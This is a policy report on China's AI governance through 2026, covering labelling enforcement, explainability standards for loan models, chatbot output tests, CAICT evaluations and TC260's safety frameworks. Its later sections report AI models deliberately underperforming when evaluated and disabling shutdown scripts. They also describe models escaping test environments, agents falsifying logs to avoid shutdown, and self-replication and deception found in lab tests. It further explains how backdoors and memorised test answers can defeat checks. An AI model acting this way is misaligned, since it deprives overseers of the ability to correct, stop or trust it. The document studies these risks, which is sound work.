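### Enforcement in 2026

Officials have enforced these rules on a large scale. The first phase of the CAC's campaign, which began in April 2026, dealt with 26,000 accounts, nine open-source datasets and more than 14,000 AI products, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) (roughly, "China's cyberspace regulator tackles AI misuse"). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that in the second phase authorities removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and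 2,400 websites and apps.

Labelling was only part of this. The CAC's notice, reprinted by the newspaper *National Business Daily*, lists seven types of case from the second phase, and none is simply a missing label or filing. The first type covers AI remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West* that distort the main characters. Others include fake disaster scenes, impersonation of public figures and disturbing videos of children. Even the cases against AI products concern chatbots with sexual or otherwise harmful content.

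香港中通社 also carried a headline about regulators' action against 13,421 accounts for false information without an AI label. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, a trade report by Mills (2026), names the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI among the apps that the CAC sanctioned over labelling. If it is right, the regulator has pursued the companies that make the tools as well as the people who post the results.

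Between May and July 2026, platforms corrected or added labels on short videos more than 1.275 million times, according to the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). These labels cover fiction and staged scenes as well as AI content, and the published examples mostly show people acting out stories, such as a father delivering food with his child. Platforms had therefore let many unlabelled videos through before the regulator intervened, but the figure does not show how many of them involved AI.

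These totals don't give a compliance rate, because they depend on how hard officials looked and nobody has reported how many AI-generated items there were to find. The CAC reported that chatbots including Doubao and Qwen had tightened their labelling, but gave no figures. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often labels on Chinese platforms survive screenshots, editing and reposting. A researcher could get a first estimate from a small test by generating a few hundred images, posting them in various altered forms and counting how many appear with an AI notice.

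### Content control and the capacity to supervise models

Many of these duties plainly serve content control. Article 4 of the generative AI measures begins with the "Core Socialist Values" and a list of prohibited content, and mentions transparency only later. A company filing a large model must submit its list of blocked keywords, and officials chose to publicise cases about content in 2026. This evidence gives some support to the view that the filings and labels are a form of censorship.

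Pi and colleagues describe the filing system as "regulatory scaffolding", which lets officials add new requirements to an existing procedure and gain experience in the process. In 2025, for example, the CAC added documents on labelling. In December 2025 it published draft rules on AI services that imitate human companions, which also rely on registration. An agency that already receives annotation rules and tests models before launch could add questions about whether a model helps with cyberattacks, for instance, much faster than an agency starting from nothing.

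The two views are compatible, but the evidence for one is stronger. The content duties appear in the legal texts and enforcement reports. The capacity is mostly an inference from the system's design, since outsiders cannot see how officials check the files. That inference would be more convincing if the CAC published results from tests on something other than content, or if officials were known to have held back a model for reasons other than content.

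Any skill that officials have gained is also more likely to be in testing a model's outputs than in explaining them. Output testing is still useful for verification, because the paired loan applications also worked by comparing answers. The larger difficulty for a foreign government is getting access to the results. Article 19 forbids the officials involved from leaking commercial secrets or unlawfully passing them to others, so Beijing would probably need a clear legal basis or the company's consent to share a model's file abroad.

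## 2021–2025: technical standards that test for explainability and disclosure

Chinese technical standards list things that an assessor can check, whereas a law can require an explanation without specifying what a good one contains. The checks for explainability are mainly in standards for finance. The standards for chatbots and other generative AI test a model's output and what its provider tells users.

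### Explaining a loan model to an assessor

The People's Bank of China issued the standard *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (roughly, "Specification for evaluating AI algorithms in financial applications"; JR/T 0221-2021) in March 2021. The central bank wrote it with the large state banks and technology companies including Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It covers security, explainability, accuracy and speed, and sets stricter requirements for uses that involve funds. The standard does not define that category, but it presumably includes loans.

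The explainability criteria depend on the type of model. Regressions and decision trees are fairly easy to follow, unlike deep learning models and "ensembles" (combinations of many simple models, often hundreds of decision trees).

| What the assessor checks, for uses involving funds | Regressions and decision trees | Deep learning and ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs make business sense, and the lender chose them on measurable grounds without obvious discrimination | Yes | Exempt |
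| The algorithm itself | Coefficients and significance tests, or a diagram of the tree and its rules | Only a statement of why such a model is necessary |
| General explanation methods | Exempt | Any three of six |
| Explanation methods based on examples | Exempt | Any two of three |
| Parameters have clear definitions, and the lender records how it tuned them | Yes | Yes |
| Stored model versions, monitoring and logs | Yes | Yes |

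The checks on inputs therefore don't apply to the models that are hardest to understand. A separate provision forbids discrimination in any model's goal by traits such as gender, age or health, but the assessor checks this by reading the design document. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found with paired loan applications would not appear in such a document, because nobody designed them.

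Suppose the model that refused the shopkeeper is an ensemble. The lender can choose from these nine methods, the first six of which are the general ones:

| Method | What the lender would do | Does it explain this refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | Give all applicants the same trading history, average their scores, and repeat with other values | No |
| Individual conditional expectation | Vary the trading history of one applicant at a time | Yes, for that input |
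| Accumulated local effects | Add up the average effects of many small changes in an input | No |
| Global surrogate | Train a simple model to imitate the complex one | Only roughly |
| Local surrogate | Train a simple model on invented applications similar to the shopkeeper's | Yes |
| Shapley values | Divide the score among the inputs | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Reverse an input and see whether the decision reverses | Yes |
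| Typical and untypical examples | Identify records that represent the data well or badly | No |
| Influential examples | Find the training records that affected the model most | Not necessarily |

The choice of methods matters a great deal to the shopkeeper, because the lender could meet the standard and still be unable to explain why this application failed. It could pass with partial dependence, accumulated local effects, a global surrogate and the last two methods in the table. These methods mostly describe the model or its data in general.

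General explanations can also mislead. Suppose that increasing an applicant's trading history from 6 to 24 months lowers the predicted risk of default from 12% to 7% on average. For the shopkeeper, whose main problem is late payments, the same change might lower it only from 18% to 17%. A lender who looked only at the average might advise the shopkeeper to reapply in 18 months, when the application would probably be refused again.

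### Whether the explanation is right

The standard sets a minimum score for accuracy but not for any explanation method. A model that separates likely defaulters from reliable borrowers must score at least 0.75 on a measure called AUC, which means it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen reliable borrower at least three times out of four. The lender can use R², where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely a global surrogate follows the original model. But a surrogate with an R² of 0.3 would not automatically fail, even though it misses most of the variation in the model's scores.

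For eight of the nine methods, the assessor only inspects the system to see that it has the required function, but for the counterfactual method, the assessor has to test the algorithm.

A working explanation function can still give wrong reasons. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, describe the usefulness of explanation techniques as "still a matter of debate". *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* sets out a way to test them. Researchers generate artificial loan data in which they decide how much each input matters, then check whether the explanation method identifies the same inputs as important. A future version of the Chinese standard could require this test, which needs no real customer data.

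Explanations can also go out of date. Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues (2026), in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (roughly, "Explainability risks of AI models in digital finance"), list model updates among the main reasons explanations fail. The central bank's standard is more helpful here because it requires lenders to keep old versions of a model, record its parameters and inputs, and log each upgrade. If the shopkeeper complained three months later, the lender could retrieve the version that refused the loan. It would also need the shopkeeper's original data, which these provisions do not expressly cover.

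The shopkeeper would see very little of this. The lender must warn users about the algorithm's inherent defects and risks, but it must also limit the information it returns to what users need, because an attacker could use detailed replies to reconstruct the model. In 2023 the central bank added a guide, JR/T 0287-2023, on disclosing information about financial algorithms, which is also only a recommendation.

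The 2021 standard is still in use, though it does not bind lenders. In October 2025 Zhou Xiangkun, a technology official at the central bank, cited it while warning about model "black boxes", according to GMT8 Press's *Speed up the implementation of relevant policy documents* (2025).

Bank supervisors went further on 18 June 2026, when the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued its first guidelines devoted to AI in banking and insurance, containing 32 principles (The Asian Banker, *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate*). The guidelines class credit approval as a high-risk use of AI (Jiang, 2026, *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance*). The lender's risk committee must approve the use of AI for this purpose and report it to the regulator, and people must be able to oversee it and intervene at key stages.

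This could help the shopkeeper, because an employee might notice a mistake. It could also take away the shopkeeper's right to refuse the decision, because that right covers only purely automated decisions.

### What a chatbot's provider must disclose

Large language models are harder to explain than a loan model with a few dozen inputs. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for financial regulators published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes both deep learning and large language models as often difficult to explain. China's general standards have mostly not addressed this problem. GB/T 42888-2023 covers the security of machine-learning algorithms. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025; roughly, "Artificial intelligence: large models, part 2") covers the testing of large models. It groups its metrics under understanding and generation, so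 it measures how well a model performs.

The most important of these standards for companies is GB/T 45654-2025, the benchmark that officials use in the large-model filing. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud were among the many organisations that drafted it. The English version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has sections on "service transparency" and on the use of customers' inputs for training, which together cover six kinds of information.

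| Information | Who receives it | Needed to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable users, situations and uses | The public, in a prominent place such as the home page | Yes |
| Use of a foundation model (the large model on which the service runs) | The public, in the same place | No |
| Limitations of the service | Users | Yes |
| Summary of the models and algorithms | Users | Yes |
| Personal information collected, and why | Users | Yes |
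| Whether the service trains on users' inputs, and how to stop this | Users | Yes, if it does so |

A company that offers its model through a programming interface must put the first five items in the technical documentation.

The second and third rows would be especially useful to an outsider. If the listed limitations include, for example, that a chatbot often invents legal citations, anyone can check this by asking it legal questions. A foreign analyst could use the foundation model's name to find out whether a tutoring app runs on an open-weight model that they can download and examine. But the standard makes this disclosure optional.

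The summary of models and algorithms is mandatory, but the standard sets no minimum level of detail. A company might be able to comply by stating that it uses a large language model and a content filter. An assessor can easily confirm that the statement exists, but it provides little evidence about the model.

### Testing the answers

The standard sets stricter requirements for what a model generates. It lists 31 risks: eight under "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two concerning inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company builds banks of questions, and an assessor draws a random sample from each.

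| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main text sets the 90% threshold. The other figures come from an appendix labelled "for reference", although companies preparing for the filing have good reason to follow it.

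The third test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The question bank must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects. The model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300. It must therefore distinguish a question about how the National People's Congress works from a request for propaganda against the state, which a crude keyword filter would often fail to do.

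An overall pass rate can hide a serious weakness. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks, so a bank of 2,000 might contain only 50 on age discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of these. If the model gave discriminatory answers to all of them and acceptable answers to everything else, it would still score 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, though the assessor would need larger samples for risks with few questions in the bank.

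In all of these tests, the assessor enters questions and judges the answers, without examining the model's internals. The provisions on backdoors come closest to an exception. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model behave differently when it receives a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training. But the assessor checks only that the company has a detection method and records of using it, so a company with a poor method could have complete records and still miss a backdoor.

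Assessors can examine the training data in more depth. People manually check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the total, with a minimum pass rate of 98%. A foreign tester with access only to the finished chatbot could not repeat these checks.

The output tests are much easier to repeat abroad, since anyone with access to the service can ask it questions, but their content is less useful to a foreign government. The 31 risks include terrorism and discrimination, which most governments care about, but none specifically concerns help with cyberattacks or building weapons, or a model that misleads its own operators. TC260 discusses some of these dangers in its Safety Governance Framework, but the framework sets no pass marks.

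### International standards and Chinese texts

China takes an active part in writing international standards on AI, but its domestic standards do not necessarily follow them. The central bank's 2021 standard depends on two other Chinese financial standards, and GB/T 45654-2025 on one Chinese standard for terminology. Every document in the latter's reference list is also Chinese. Neither standard names as a basis IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI from the international engineers' association IEEE, or the work on explainability at the standards bodies ISO and IEC. (The IEEE guide appeared only in 2024, too late for the central bank's standard.)

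The techniques are more international than the references, since banks and researchers in many countries use Shapley values, surrogates and partial dependence plots. A European assessor could therefore read a Chinese lender's Shapley values without much difficulty, but would have no agreed international threshold for deciding whether they are good enough.

### CAICT's voluntary evaluations

CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, also tests models, with help from an industry alliance that encourages companies to take part. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, was unusually broad. It included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.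 All 15 models in CAICT's published hallucination results had rates above 10%.

Ding first took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he corrected himself after finding detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT had assessed nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek:

| Risk rating | Models |
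|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

These results show that CAICT will give Chinese models poor ratings, which makes its evaluations more credible than a scheme in which everyone passes. But CAICT anonymises most of its results. A software company choosing a coding model can learn that two of the 15 performed badly, but may not be able to find out which. Anonymity probably encourages companies to volunteer, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. All three companies release open weights for many of their models, so foreign researchers could repeat the tests if CAICT published the questions and named the versions.

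Some of CAICT's other findings are hard to interpret for similar reasons. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. An increase from 1% to 3% would fit that figure, but so would a much more worrying increase from 20% to 60%.

A joint test with Ant Group, the financial technology company, is more informative because the model, DeepSeek's R1, is named. R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories in 6% of cases, which an assessor who read only the final answers could have missed. The reasoning can therefore contain risky material, but the test does not establish whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

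For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme includes coding models, AI smartphones, the platforms on which companies develop large models, and automated tests that use AI agents. The tests are mainly for safety and security, and none of those Ding lists is for explainability.

### Paperwork and memorised answers

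Critics of such standards say that companies will learn to satisfy the assessor without making their models safer or easier to understand. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector* that regulators tend to apply the same demands to around 4,000 institutions of very different sizes, and that small banks, which cannot carry out complex explainability reviews, resort to "formal compliance" to avoid liability. Lin bases the claim about small banks on another scholar's work rather than on a measurement of what they do, but the concern is plausible because a bank can take just an afternoon to write a statement of why it needs deep learning. Lin would prefer requirements that vary with risk, as in Singapore's proposed guidelines, under which high-risk uses would face independent validation and low-risk uses lighter checks.

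Much of GB/T 45654-2025 has the same weakness, because the assessor often checks only that a document exists and mentions the right subjects. This still has some value, since a company that has to record its search for backdoors is more likely to search for them, and false records could later serve as evidence against it.

The output tests avoid much of the paperwork, but a model can pass them by memorising answers. The standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require companies to keep the training questions separate from the test questions. If they overlap, a high score may only show that the model has learned the answers to those questions. An assessor could check for this by rewording a few hundred questions. A model that scored 97% on the originals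 and 80% on the reworded versions would probably have memorised many of the answers.

A fixed question bank can also miss unexpected failures. Researchers at Peking University found that the harmless phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason without stopping, and a list of dangerous questions would be very unlikely to include that phrase.

Supporters of fixed tests can reply that these at least make results comparable, whereas an expert who improvises will treat every model differently. This is a good argument for CAICT's evaluations, in which one organisation tests several companies' models. It is much weaker for GB/T 45654-2025, because each company builds its own question bank. A score of 95% on one company's questions may be less impressive than 91% on another's harder ones. The standard also requires monthly updates to the banks, which makes memorisation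 less useful but makes a model's March results harder to compare with its September results. A testing body could reduce both problems by giving every model the same secret set of questions and replacing only part of it each time.

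## 2024–2026: explainability as protection against loss of control

A secret set of test questions is only useful if a model answers them as it would in ordinary use. By September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards, no longer assumed this. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions reports of models that recognised they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse and hid this to get a more favourable result.

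Suppose regulators restrict any model that can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A model able to complete 80 could fail half of those on purpose, score 40 and escape the restriction. Testers might catch it by disguising the tasks as ordinary work and seeing whether the score rises, but a capable model might still recognise the test. The testers could then no longer trust its answers, so evidence from its internals would be valuable.

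The explanation in the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law is meant to help the person affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower. In the hacking example, an explanation would instead help the people responsible for controlling the system. Chinese policy has moved towards this second purpose since 2024, as officials have grown more concerned about "loss of control" (失控), in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. But the official texts have changed their treatment of control much more than their treatment of explainability.

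### The same risk in three versions

TC260 has published a version of its Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework has no legal force, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. The framework can also lead to standards quickly. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

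Poor explainability is the first risk listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Deep learning is complex, so people cannot easily predict a system's output, correct faults quickly, or trace their cause and hold someone accountable. The framework lists bias and discrimination separately. TC260 was therefore already treating explainability partly as a matter of control in 2024, although it had ordinary faults in mind more than AI systems resisting human control.

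Under the countermeasure, developers and providers should keep improving explainability until they can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and results, "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". This standard would rule out a fluent but false chain of thought, such as the loan explanations that left out religion. Probably no company could have met it for a large language model in 2024.

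TC260 asked much less of developers in practice. None of its ten guidelines for them mentions explainability. Under these guidelines, developers should test their models regularly, write detailed test reports and keep old versions they can return to. The guidelines for service providers come closer to the 2021 right, because providers should "prepare explanatory plans when AI decisions exert significant impact".

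The same risk list ends with loss of control, classed as a future ethical risk. The risk is that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The two technical measures under that heading are emergency controls in important sectors and the prevention of discrimination. TC260 comes closest to linking loss of control to explainability in a passage on research, where it hopes that explainable systems will cause less harm through unintended decisions.

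### Stopping a system without understanding it

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, made human control much more prominent. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which let an operator shut a system down.

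Explainability remained one of the technical measures, alongside watermarks and kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A kill switch has an advantage over an explanation because an operator can use it without knowing why the system misbehaved. But someone must first notice the misbehaviour, and the switch must still work.

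*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) also describes a shift in TC260's advice from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 of the framework has five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A highly autonomous system could therefore face stricter safeguards than a simpler one doing the same job.

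Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious about how much it will matter in practice. Control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

### Models that resist shutdown

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre helped with the drafting, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026; roughly, "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

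The entry on explainability is nearly the same as in 2024. TC260 now calls the reasoning process "not transparent" instead of a black or grey box, and mentions faults and errors as well as anomalies. It still says that people therefore struggle to predict an output, find its cause, correct it and assign responsibility.

However, the entry is no longer first, because a new group of "model safety risks" now precedes it. One of these is "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

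A box in the text cites industry reports that some models continued a task after users told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others reportedly broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models or the reports, so readers cannot check these accounts from the framework alone. TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for controlling and interrupting AI, and for the validity of safety tests.

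| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | First risk on the list; developers and providers should keep improving it | One of the technical countermeasures | First risk under "algorithms", after the new model risks |
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | Human control comes first in the appendix on trustworthy AI | Prevention is one of five governing principles; the text describes reported incidents |
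| Means of control | Emergency controls in important sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, logs | Monitoring, early warning, traceability, emergency response |
| Developers and companies | Test, report and keep old versions | Follow guidelines for each stage of the life cycle | Build safety into every step from design to withdrawal |

The change in version 3.0 gives a strong reason to study models' internals, though the entry on explainability does not mention deception. If a model can hide its abilities from evaluators, TC260's own output tests, such as the 95% refusal rate in the standard used for large-model filings, become weaker evidence, and explanations of the model's internals become more useful.

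Another new entry concerns the safety mechanisms of closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs them alone, under rules that outsiders find hard to audit or verify. With an open model, anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Foreign testers therefore face a trade-off. They can study an open-weight model in detail, but a company may then run a copy without the safeguards.

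TC260's partners would deal with such problems mainly through more checking. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026; roughly, "What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of evaluation, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says regular professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

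The three layers would make it harder for a company to misreport its results. They would be less effective against a model that misleads everyone who tests it, unless at least one tester used a method the model could not anticipate.

### A Chernobyl for AI

Some Chinese scholars connect transparency and disaster more directly. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for the kind of AI failure China should plan for. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, proposes three safety baselines. One is transparency, which would cover the inner workings of algorithms, interactions between people and machines, and data flows.

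Weng's transparency baseline is mainly meant to help investigators assign responsibility after an accident and to help people understand the system. A separate baseline covers prevention, with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Similarly, instruments that record what happened inside a nuclear reactor help investigators, but the operators also need temperature limits and a reliable way to shut the reactor down.

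Explanations can also help prevent accidents if researchers obtain them beforehand. For example, if researchers found that a model recognised shutdown commands and prepared to evade them, the developer could delay its release. The methods would have to be reliable enough to justify holding back a commercially valuable product.

### Tracing what an agent did

Much of the recent Chinese work on control concerns agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage costs, and the agent deletes the only backup of the company's customer records. A log might show that the agent listed 40 storage folders at 02:10, gained administrator rights at 02:12 and deleted 12 folders at 02:13.

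From this record, engineers can see which permission made the deletion possible, and managers can find out who granted it. But the log may not show why the agent chose that folder. In version 3.0, TC260 lists several kinds of failure that could produce the same three lines. The agent might have misunderstood the instruction, an attacker might have hijacked its goal, or someone might have tampered with its memory. Each requires a different repair, so engineers still need an explanation even when they can trace the action.

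In 2026 TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention. TC260 proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years, probably starting with a general security framework. The others include standards for testing agents and for multi-agent systems.

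An agent could also falsify the log. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten advanced models in situations where an agent could complete its task only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When agents faced a possible shutdown, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers built these dilemmas to provoke misconduct, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, but they are a good reason to have a separate system write the log and to prevent the agent from editing it.

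A separate monitor can also search the record for explanations. AgentDoG, developed by Shanghai AI Lab, classifies where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. For the deleted backup, it might identify the source as a malicious instruction in a file, the failure as the agent obeying it and the harm as lost data. The lab released three versions, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a benchmark of 500 human-verified agent interactions. It reports that AgentDoG diagnoses such failures better than much larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

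This form of explainability is practical because an engineer can act on the diagnosis. But it explains the agent's visible behaviour, which can be misleading. In tests at Fudan University, weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate actions. A monitor that checks only visible behaviour might approve those actions, so it will probably work best on failures that aren't disguised.

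### Binding rules on AI risk

Article 20, the first provision on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, took effect in January 2026 but added little. It calls on the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. The article could still give later rules a clearer legal basis.

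On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. The 2025 draft had required this only "where conditions permit". The draft listed transparency and explainability among the points for review, and AI Safety in China describes the final version as largely the same.

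Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An institution can pay an outside service centre to do either review, but the same centre cannot do both for one project. This rule gives the second reviewers some independence, although it does not stop a centre from approving weak projects to attract customers.

Ethics review takes place early, when a design is still easy to change. The committee can ask whether researchers plan to keep logs, test for deception or study the model's internals, but it cannot examine the model's behaviour because the model does not exist yet. The information it gathers stays mostly within the institution and any centre it hires, so the review gives a foreign government very little to check. Much will depend on the supporting standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write on risk assessment and reviewers' skills.

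Regulators can require human intervention more easily than explanation, but it can be expensive for companies. The CAC's December 2025 draft on AI companions would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. In the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, the company must instead take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company with millions of users would struggle to keep staff ready to take over every such conversation. The change suggests that officials will relax a requirement for human control when it is hard to meet at scale, even if the danger is immediate and easy to understand.

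Under TC260's voluntary guidelines on AI emergencies, from September 2025, companies should monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, prepare response teams, and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidelines define four levels of severity, with large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest. They do not cover loss of control, though a company could use the same reporting channels if an agent did not stop when instructed to.

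### Promises from companies and laboratories

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the industry alliance that works with CAICT. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be more open about their safety measures. A company can keep the second promise by publicly describing its procedures without providing evidence that they work.

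Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large models, joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish how they assess severe risks, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit justifies. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, including their own governments. The Chinese government could therefore learn considerably more from a Chinese company than foreign governments do.

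In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. In the lab's first results, no model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models crossed it.

These lines are more useful to an outsider than a general promise of safety, because someone else can repeat a test and dispute the result. But they depend heavily on how the test is designed. Later in 2025, according to AI Safety in China, the same laboratory reported that over half of 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers had created situations in which a model might copy itself, such as a sudden increase in workload or a cut in its computing resources.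 A model could look safe in one set of scenarios and worrying in another, and neither result would explain why it copied itself.

In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that advanced systems are safe. Doing so would require more than a list of procedures. But the article does not bind either company, and both have commercial reasons to limit what they publish.

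### Explainability in the scholars' draft laws

*Science* also brought together two competing drafters. Zhou Hui leads the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) draft of an AI law, and Zhang Linghan leads the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) draft, whose articles on explainability were discussed earlier. A group at Nanjing University published a third draft on 9 April 2026. None of the three drafts has official status.

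| Draft | Form | Disclosure and explanation | Dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS | Comprehensive law, about 30 pages | Transparency and explainability are general principles | A licence for activities on a "negative list" |
| CUPL | Comprehensive law, about 30 pages | Basic information about products; explanations for people significantly affected | Extra duties for "critical AI" |
| Nanjing | Basic law, 13 pages | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users; rights for people affected | Bans on some uses; a list of high-risk activities |

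The CUPL draft keeps explainability close to its older purpose, and its explainability articles would not require a developer to investigate whether a model was deceiving its testers.

A licence under the CASS draft could be more useful for control, because officials could refuse permission until they had adequate evidence. This would matter most for a model that is dangerous before its public release. Licensing would require officials who can judge the evidence, and a list that is updated as new capabilities appear.

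The Nanjing draft would ban uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk activities include AI in finance, health care and the courts, so the loan model would probably count. It also covers systems whose capacity for automated decisions, social mobilisation or spread across borders may cause systemic risk. It does not name deception or resistance to shutdown among these capabilities, although a powerful agent might qualify because it makes automated decisions.

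### One law or many

China still had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026. That month, Caixin reported the planning official's promise of "basic and comprehensive" legislation. The phrase could describe either a short basic law or a long comprehensive one, so it does not show which kind of law officials prefer.

Supporters of a single law want to make the existing rules simpler and more consistent. The *Science* paper suggests a consolidated law as one way to do this. It could also make it easier to establish what a company must disclose, because those requirements are currently scattered over many texts.

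The risk of losing control of AI is a further argument for a new statute. The *Science* paper notes that Chinese rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without completing the large-model filing. If the model deceived its developers or escaped from a test, the harm could occur before the public had access to it. Since departmental rules need grounds in higher law, a new statute could give regulators clearer authority over models before their public release.

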